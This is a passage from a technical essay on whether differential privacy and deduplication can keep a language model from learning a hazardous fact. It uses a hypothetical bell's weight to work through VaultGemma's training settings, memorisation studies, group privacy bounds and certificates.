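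The largest additions now come from language models that rewrite existing text. Olmo 3's second training stage includes 101 million question-and-answer documents generated from Reddit posts and 16 million generated from Wikipedia. The K2 Team used much more synthetic text, about 10 trillion tokens, and four of their six models trained on 22 trillion tokens in total. They deduplicated their web text thoroughly before generating new documents from it.

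One of their pipelines started with about 6 million questions. For each one, software retrieved the eight most relevant documents from an index of 994 million. A language model then wrote new texts based on those documents in many forms, such as lesson plans, legal memoranda and documentary scripts. This produced 1.1 billion documents, or more than 180 for each question. If one of the eight source documents gave the weight of the Vellin bell, and a tenth of the new texts kept it, that question would add about 18 records to the group.

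The team worked hard to vary these texts, and measured variety by how well a large sample compresses. Repeated phrases make text easier to compress, so this measure detects repetitive wording, but it can't detect a fact that appears in different words in a lesson plan, a memorandum and a script. Varied wording makes synthetic data useful for training, but it also makes repeated facts hard to find with MinHash.

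### When deduplication breaks the privacy guarantee

Deduplication can also undermine differential privacy. The proof for DP-SGD compares two training datasets that differ in one record. But developers deduplicate their data before training, and one document can change which others the filter removes, so adding a single document can change more than one record in the training dataset.

Suppose each of the ten reposts replaces a different tenth of the Vellin article, and the filter matches documents with a similarity of at least 0.8. Each repost has a similarity of 0.82 with the article but only 0.67 with the other reposts. Filters usually chain matches, putting two documents in the same cluster if both match a third. If the article is in the corpus, it links all ten reposts, and only one of the 11 documents survives. Without the article, no two reposts match, and all ten survive. Adding the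 article to the corpus therefore removes nine or ten of the reposts from the training data.

Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, used deduplication in an attack. They made 256 altered versions of one CIFAR-10 image, each similar to the original but not to the other versions. The filter removed all the altered versions as duplicates if the original was in the dataset, and kept them otherwise. An attacker who can add such images to the dataset can therefore find out whether the original was there by testing whether the model has learned the altered versions, which is much easier than detecting a single image.

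The team trained 128 models with DP-SGD on the filtered data, with and without the original, and estimated the smallest ε consistent with the attack's success rate.

| ε according to the DP-SGD calculation | Actual ε for the collected data |
|---|---|
| 1 | at least 7.5 |
| 1.5 | at least 17 |
| 3 | at least 22 |

DP-SGD's guarantee was correct for the filtered dataset, but filtering had turned two collections that differed in one image into training datasets that differed in 256. Debenedetti and colleagues conclude that a guarantee for the collected data has to account for both filtering and training. A developer could, for instance, limit how many training records one collected document can change and use the group bound for that number.

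Exact hashing doesn't have this problem if the software keeps one copy of each distinct text, because adding a document to the collection then adds at most one text to the training data.

Even with exact hashing, the result of a deletion request depends on whether the developer removes the document before or after deduplication. Suppose the filter has kept one of the 15 identical newspaper articles and somebody asks the developer to delete it. If the developer removes it from the filtered data and retrains, the new model doesn't train on the article. If the developer removes it from the original crawl and reruns the pipeline, the filter keeps one of the other 14 copies, and the new model trains on the same text. Both procedures count as retraining without the deleted document, so a certificate needs to specify which one defines the reference model.

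### What happens to the 40 documents

How many of the documents about the Vellin bell survive depends on details that the example has so far left open. Suppose that:

- the 15 copies are identical once the software has extracted their text;
- seven of the ten reposts make small changes, and the other three replace at least half of the article;
- one of those three also rewrites the paragraph that gives the weight;
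- an embedding filter recognises the six full paraphrases but not the four passing mentions or the five independent reports;
- each method works on the whole corpus at once and makes no mistakes above its threshold.

The table shows how many documents still give the weight after each method is used alone. The last column uses the illustrative curve 1 − e^(−k/5) from the discussion of partial deletion.

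| Method | What survives | Documents left | Model states the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Everything | 40 | 99.97% |
| Exact hashing | 1 article, 10 reposts, 10 paraphrases, 5 reports | 26 | 99.4% |
| Repeated-passage removal | 1 article, 1 repost, 10 paraphrases, 5 reports | 17 | 97% |
| MinHash | 1 article, 3 reposts, 10 paraphrases, 5 reports | 19 | 98% |
| Embedding similarity | 1 article, 4 passing mentions, 5 reports | 10 | 86% |

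The first three methods combined still leave 17 documents, because none of them removes the paraphrases or the independent reports. Embedding similarity leaves ten, which is still more than the seven at which the bound for this fact becomes vacuous at ε = 2.

The number of records can grow again from 17. If the developer deduplicates each crawl separately and every page appears in four crawls, there are 68 records. If the developer instead deduplicates all the crawls together, but the pipeline uses documents in the top 5% for quality seven times each, and the article and one of the travel guides qualify, that adds 12 records, for a total of 29. If a language model then rewrites five of the original 17 documents in four styles each and keeps the weight in every version, the total is 49, more than before deduplication. A search for the article's wording would find its seven copies and miss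 nearly all of the other 42 records.

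## Extending the guarantee to the whole group

If deduplication still leaves 17 or 49 records that state the bell's weight, a developer can try to set the privacy guarantee for the whole group from the start, by adding enough noise to hide k records together. VaultGemma is a good example for working out what this would involve, because Google has published its training settings and outside researchers have tested how much repeated text it can reproduce.

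### What VaultGemma's settings imply for 40 sequences

In VaultGemma's model card, Google promises to limit what the model's outputs can reveal about "any single training example". An example is one 1,024-token sequence, and each repeat counts as a separate example. Because the sampling can draw a document up to seven times (fewer than three for most sources, according to *VaultGemma*), the 40 documents about the bell might supply anywhere from 40 to 280 sequences.

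The standard group bound gives no meaningful guarantee for 13 sequences when calculated from only the published ε and δ. The training settings allow a better calculation. Google trained the model for 100,000 steps with a noise multiplier σ of 0.61, drawing each batch of about 518,000 sequences at random from roughly 13 billion.

At those settings, each sequence comes up about four times during training, and 40 sequences come up about 163 times in total. In the worst case, all 163 gradients have the maximum length L and point the same way, which gives a combined push of 163 × L. The noise in that direction, added up over 100,000 steps, has a standard deviation of about 194 × L, which is larger than the group's worst-case push.

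An attacker who saw the weights after every step could learn more than the total reveals. To allow for this, write q for the chance that a batch includes a given sequence, T for the number of steps and p for the rate at which a model could guess the fact without the group. The probability that the trained model states the fact is then at most about

√(p × e^C), where C = T × (kq)² × (e^(1/σ²) − 1)

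This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality if we ignore the few batches that contain more than one member of the group. For 40 sequences, C is about 3.5. If a model could guess the fact once in a million attempts, the limit is about 0.6% for 40 sequences and reaches 100% at roughly 80.

This is a rough calculation, not a certificate, but it considerably changes the conclusion. VaultGemma's noise gives real protection to the weight of the bell if each of the 40 documents supplies one sequence, but the limit is useless if each supplies two. The published ε and δ are the same in both cases, so readers can't use them to tell which case applies.

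### Two tests of memorised text

Google tested VaultGemma for memorisation on about a million passages, sampled uniformly across its training corpora. It gave the model 50 tokens from each passage and checked whether the model continued with the next 50. The model never reproduced them, either exactly or with up to 10% of the text changed. The same test detected memorisation in every version of Gemma trained without differential privacy.

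Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, looked for passages that VaultGemma was more likely to have memorised. They started with 15,000 passages of 100 tokens that each occur at least five times in the Pile, where the first half of each passage is always followed by the same text. They excluded passages that repeat a few tokens over and over, and passages whose ending already appears in the beginning. After conversion to VaultGemma's tokens, 14,460 passages were left.

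| | Google | Diwan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Passages tested | about 1 million | 14,460 |
| Selection | uniform sample of the training data | at least five copies in the Pile |
| VaultGemma, exact | none | 7.6% |
| VaultGemma, up to 10% changed | none | 12.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, exact | not tested | 10.7% |
| Gemma2-2B, exact | not given as a number | 10.9% |

With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's exact rate rose to 9.8%. When the model had to produce 75 tokens instead of 50, the rate was 4.3%. Its rates are about 30% below those of the two non-private models, but neither is a perfect comparison. Llama-3.2-1B is about the same size but had different training data, and Gemma2-2B had the same data mixture but is twice as large.

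The two results are compatible because most passages in a uniform sample probably occur only once. If VaultGemma completes 7.6% of heavily repeated passages, Google should have seen at least three completions unless such passages made up less than about 4 in 100,000 of its sample.

However, Diwan and colleagues counted copies in the Pile, and nobody outside Google can count them in VaultGemma's training data. A passage with five copies in the Pile could have 500 in VaultGemma's data, or none. Some passages may also be predictable. Liu and colleagues found that models can complete text absent from their training data when it follows a pattern or has close variants in that data. Predictable text such as licence notices and website boilerplate would pass Diwan and colleagues' filters.

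The privacy guarantee helps to interpret the 7.6%. If a model could guess a passage once in a million attempts and the passage occurs in five training sequences, the standard bound on the chance that the model completes it is 2%. Most of the completed passages must therefore be easier to guess than that or occur in more than five sequences. One of them contains an SHA-1 hash, a code of 160 effectively random bits. Given the first half, VaultGemma produced the other 80 bits, which are practically impossible to guess. With five copies, the bound would be about 4 in 10 million, so VaultGemma's training data almost certainly contain this hash more than five times.

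### What the noise costs

VaultGemma scores 11.24 on TriviaQA and Gemma 3 1B scores 39.75, the largest gap between the two models on the seven tests Google reports. VaultGemma scores 22 points lower on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a short text, and only 3 points lower on a test of social reasoning. Gemma 3 is newer and was trained differently, so privacy noise may not explain the whole difference.

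Ramesh and colleagues compared VaultGemma with several non-private models, including Gemma2-2B, which was trained on the same data mixture. They gave each model the titles of Wikipedia articles and had it write the articles. Software then split the generated text into single claims and checked them against the real articles.

| Share of claims supported | VaultGemma | Gemma2-2B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 XL |
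|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles on AI | 43.2% | 49.4% | 51.9% | 27.7% |
| Articles on science | 39.5% | 50.3% | 50.4% | 39.1% |
| Other Wikipedia articles | 22.0% | 28.7% | 26.6% | 17.6% |

VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2 XL on the science articles, even though GPT-2 XL dates from 2019 and could not have trained on them, since they all appeared after 2020. VaultGemma had probably trained on them and retained little.

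A model that lacks a fact may still answer. In separate fine-tuning experiments, Ramesh and colleagues found that privacy noise spreads a model's predictions over more possible words, some of them wrong. A wrong answer may be as good as no answer when the fact is hazardous, but it is worse when the fact is harmless.

A guarantee for k sequences needs more noise than the guarantee for one sequence described above. OpenDP's *The Local Model*, a guide to differential privacy, illustrates the simplest case with statistics about taxi trips. If one person may take up to ten trips, protecting each person needs ten times as much noise as protecting each trip.

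Training in random batches follows a more complicated rule. For a long run, the number μ from *Gaussian Differential Privacy* is roughly

μ = k × q × √T × √(e^(1/σ²) − 1)

and ε = 2 at VaultGemma's δ corresponds to a μ of about 0.33. The formula is inaccurate for a single sequence, where rare events in individual steps matter most, but it works well from about 40 upwards. The table keeps VaultGemma's batch size, number of steps and corpus.

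| Sequences covered at ε = 2 | Noise multiplier | Compared with VaultGemma |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 1 × |
| 40 | 1.7 | 3 × |
| 280 | 11 | 18 × |
| 1,000 | 39 | 64 × |
| 10,000 | 390 | 640 × |

Extending the guarantee to 40 sequences takes surprisingly little extra noise, because VaultGemma already needs a good deal of noise to hide one sequence in the few batches that contain it. Beyond that, the noise grows in proportion to the group's size.

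Developers usually compensate for noise with larger batches. Google's *VaultGemma* post explains that the model's final error depends mainly on its size, the number of training steps and the ratio of noise to batch size. Larger batches hardly help with a large group, because doubling the batch also doubles the average number of the group's records in it, and so doubles the noise needed. To cover 280 sequences at VaultGemma's ratio of noise to batch size, a developer would need a corpus about 18 times as large, or some 230 trillion tokens, with no more copies of the fact. Training for fewer steps also reduces the noise needed, but only in proportion to the square root of the number of steps, and the model then learns less. Google already used 2,048 specialised chips to train VaultGemma.

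In practice, noise set for single records can protect much larger groups than the certificate covers. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) planted email addresses and phone numbers in fine-tuning data between 1 and 50 times. They gave four models the text that came before each address or number and checked whether the output contained the planted item. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models produced between 46% and almost all of the items planted 50 times. After private fine-tuning at ε = 5, they produced none of them, even with ten attempts each. The generic group bound for 50 copies is ε = 250, which guarantees nothing.

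The sample was small, with 80 items each planted 50 times and three training runs per model, so a true leak rate of about 1% for any one model could have gone unnoticed. The protection also reduced accuracy on MNLI, a test with three possible answers. VaultGemma fell from 54% after ordinary fine-tuning to 32%, no better than guessing, and Gemma-2-2B fell from 87% to 74%. Clipping the gradients without adding noise preserved accuracy but did not reliably prevent leaks, and at 50 copies one model leaked more with clipping than without it.

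### The guarantee covers useful facts too

Suppose a developer accepts the extra noise and obtains ε = 2 for every group of 40 records. The model will then rarely be able to give the weight of the Vellin bell. But if 12 documents give the height of the Vellin lighthouse and 35 describe where the ferry docks, the model will rarely be able to give those facts either, unless it can guess them.

The definition requires the inequality to hold for *every* group of k records and *every* set of models, including the models that reproduce the ferry's dock and those that reproduce the weight of the bell. The training software clips each gradient and adds noise in the same way, whatever facts the text contains. A guarantee for k records therefore limits how likely the trained model is to reproduce any hard-to-guess fact found in k or fewer records, whether the fact is hazardous, useful or trivial.

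The guarantee could cover hazardous facts and spare useful ones only if the useful facts appeared in more records, and there is no reason to expect that they do. A hazardous fact from a standard textbook may appear in thousands of records, while the side effects of an uncommon medicine may appear in a few dozen. The trivia questions that Kandpal and Deng's team studied give some idea of how much useful knowledge would be lost. By the rough estimate used earlier, the facts they test typically appear in between 30 and 30,000 records each. A guarantee for 40 records would affect only the rarest of these facts, but one for 10,000 would cover a large part of the range.

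The protection also depends on how easily a model can guess a fact. In the bound that Che and colleagues study, the guessing rate includes whatever an attacker can infer from the rest of the corpus. A model trained with this guarantee can therefore still work out a fact from general principles that thousands of documents explain. This preserves much useful knowledge, but it also leaves any hazardous fact that a capable model can derive. The model most reliably loses arbitrary facts, such as names, dates and measurements.

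A developer could accept that loss and let the model look up rare facts in a library of documents. Someone would then have to keep the 40 documents about the bell out of the library, which requires the same search as deleting them from the training data.

### Protecting only the flagged documents

One way to avoid this loss is to apply the strong guarantee only to documents that a search has flagged as hazardous, and to train normally on the rest. The model could then learn the ferry's dock from 35 documents without any noise.

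Suppose the search flags only the 25 copies and reposts of the newspaper article. The model still trains normally on the other 15 documents, as it does with partial deletion. On the illustrative curve, it therefore outputs the weight in 95% of training runs, however well the noise hides the 25 flagged documents.

Leaving out the flagged documents would hide the fact just as well, without any noise. A developer might still want to keep them for their other content, such as a travel guide's description of the lighthouse. But noise strong enough to hide all 25 documents would also hide most of the information about the lighthouse that appears only in those documents.

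The draft *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a similar limitation for statistics. If an organisation publishes some figures with differential privacy and others from the same data without it, protecting the first set does not reduce the risk from the second. *VaultGemma* applies this reasoning to developers who use differential privacy only for fine-tuning, which leaves all the data used in earlier training unprotected and can create a false sense of security.

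Noor and colleagues tested the reverse case by adding secrets to VaultGemma through ordinary fine-tuning after its private pre-training. The pre-training did not protect them. The fine-tuned model produced 46% of the secrets that appeared 50 times.

Near and Darais also describe *bounding contributions*, a common way to turn a guarantee for single events into one for people. If a customer has made hundreds of purchases, the software keeps at most k of them, discards the rest, and adds enough noise to cover k purchases. This works because every purchase has a customer number. Keeping at most k documents about the bell would require a similar label for facts, and a developer who had such a label could discard all 40 documents.

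### A theorem that requires one record per work

Copyright law raises a closely related problem, because a model can reproduce a protected work that appears in many training documents. In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, Cohen (2025) asks when a developer can promise users that they will not accidentally copy such a work.

His definition compares the real model with a *clean-room* model, trained on the same data without anything that *stems from* the work in question, such as copies, adaptations and parodies. Let β be the largest probability with which a given user would produce something too similar to an excluded work even with the clean-room model. A careful user can keep β very small. If training satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy and the training data stem from N copyrighted works, Cohen proves that the user's real risk of copying any protected work is at most

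(e^ε × N + 1) × β + N × δ

With VaultGemma's ε and δ, 200,000 works and a β of one in a billion, this is about 0.15%.

The theorem holds only for a *golden* dataset, in which at most one item stems from any copyrighted work. Removing everything that stems from a work then changes at most one record, so the ordinary guarantee applies. If five items could stem from each work, group privacy would replace e^ε with e^(5ε), and the limit in this example would exceed 100%.

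Cohen considers a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items feasible but expensive, and calls one large enough to pre-train a general-purpose model "hopeless". Deciding whether one text stems from another requires legal judgement, and the source that two texts share may not be in the dataset. If only part of the dataset meets the condition, the guarantee still holds for the works that do.

Even a golden dataset would not solve the problem of the bell, because copyright protects the wording of the newspaper article but not the fact that the bell weighs 412 kilograms. The dataset would have to reduce the 15 copies, the reposts and the close paraphrases to one document. It could keep the foundry's ledger and the other four independent reports, because none of them derives from anyone else's work. That leaves at least six records of the weight, for which the standard bound is 16%. The four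 passing mentions might also stay, because they take only a fact from the article, and with ten records the bound is close to 100%.

His proposal for who should pay when copying happens applies better here. The model's provider would compensate the user if the copied work appears too often in the training data. Experts could determine this by examining the data, whereas nobody can check how careful the user was. A developer who certifies that a hazardous fact has been removed could accept a similar test, in which an outside examiner searches the training data for records the developer missed.

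### What an informative certificate would contain

Near and Darais write that the choice of unit is in many ways more important for real-world privacy than ε. In their example, one customer buys 610 of the 632 pumpkin spice lattes that a shop sells in a month. A guarantee for single purchases hides whether the shop sold 632 or 633, but might still reveal whether this customer bought fewer than 30 or more than 200. They recommend writing down two situations that an attacker should be unable to tell apart, then checking whether the corresponding datasets are neighbours under the chosen unit.

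For the bell, the two situations are a corpus with 40 documents that give its weight and a corpus with none. These corpora are not neighbours if the unit is a document or a sequence, so the certificate needs a statement about groups. NIST presented its draft as a first step towards standards for certifying such systems, and later replaced it with a final version under the same title, by Near, Darais and colleagues (2025).

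A certificate for the bell's weight could contain the following information.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Unit | One training sequence of 1,024 tokens; a document can supply up to seven |
| Group size covered | 40 sequences |
| Guarantee at that size | ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for all 40 together |
| Training settings | Noise multiplier, batch size, number of steps, size of the corpus |
| Search for the fact | Number of documents found and deleted, estimated recall, and how the developer measured it |

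Near and Darais warn that guarantees with different units are not directly comparable, and neither are values of ε with different values of δ. They also ask developers to report the original privacy parameters so that others can do their own conversions. This is useful for VaultGemma, because its settings let others derive a limit for 40 sequences that they could not derive from its ε and δ alone.

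*Recall*, the share of the group that the search found, belongs in the certificate because a developer can combine a search with a privacy guarantee. If the developer deletes the found documents before training starts, the guarantee has to cover only the documents that the search missed. A good search therefore allows a much smaller k, with less noise and less damage to useful facts. If the search finds 36 of the 40 documents and each of the remaining four supplies one sequence, the limit at VaultGemma's ε and δ is 0.3%.

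Recall is difficult to measure because nobody has a list of the documents that a search missed. One option is to run two different searches and compare the results, as ecologists do when they catch, mark and recapture animals. Suppose a search for names finds 30 documents about the bell, a search for similar meanings finds 24, and 20 documents are in both lists. The second search found two thirds of the first search's documents. If it also found two thirds of the whole group, the group has 36 documents. Together, the two searches found 34, so the developer would estimate that two are missing.

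In fact, six documents are missing. The estimate assumes the searches fail independently, but both are likely to miss the same documents, such as a ledger that lists the bell by a casting number. At the same ε and δ, the limit on the model's chance of stating the weight rises from 55 in a million with two documents left to 16% with six.
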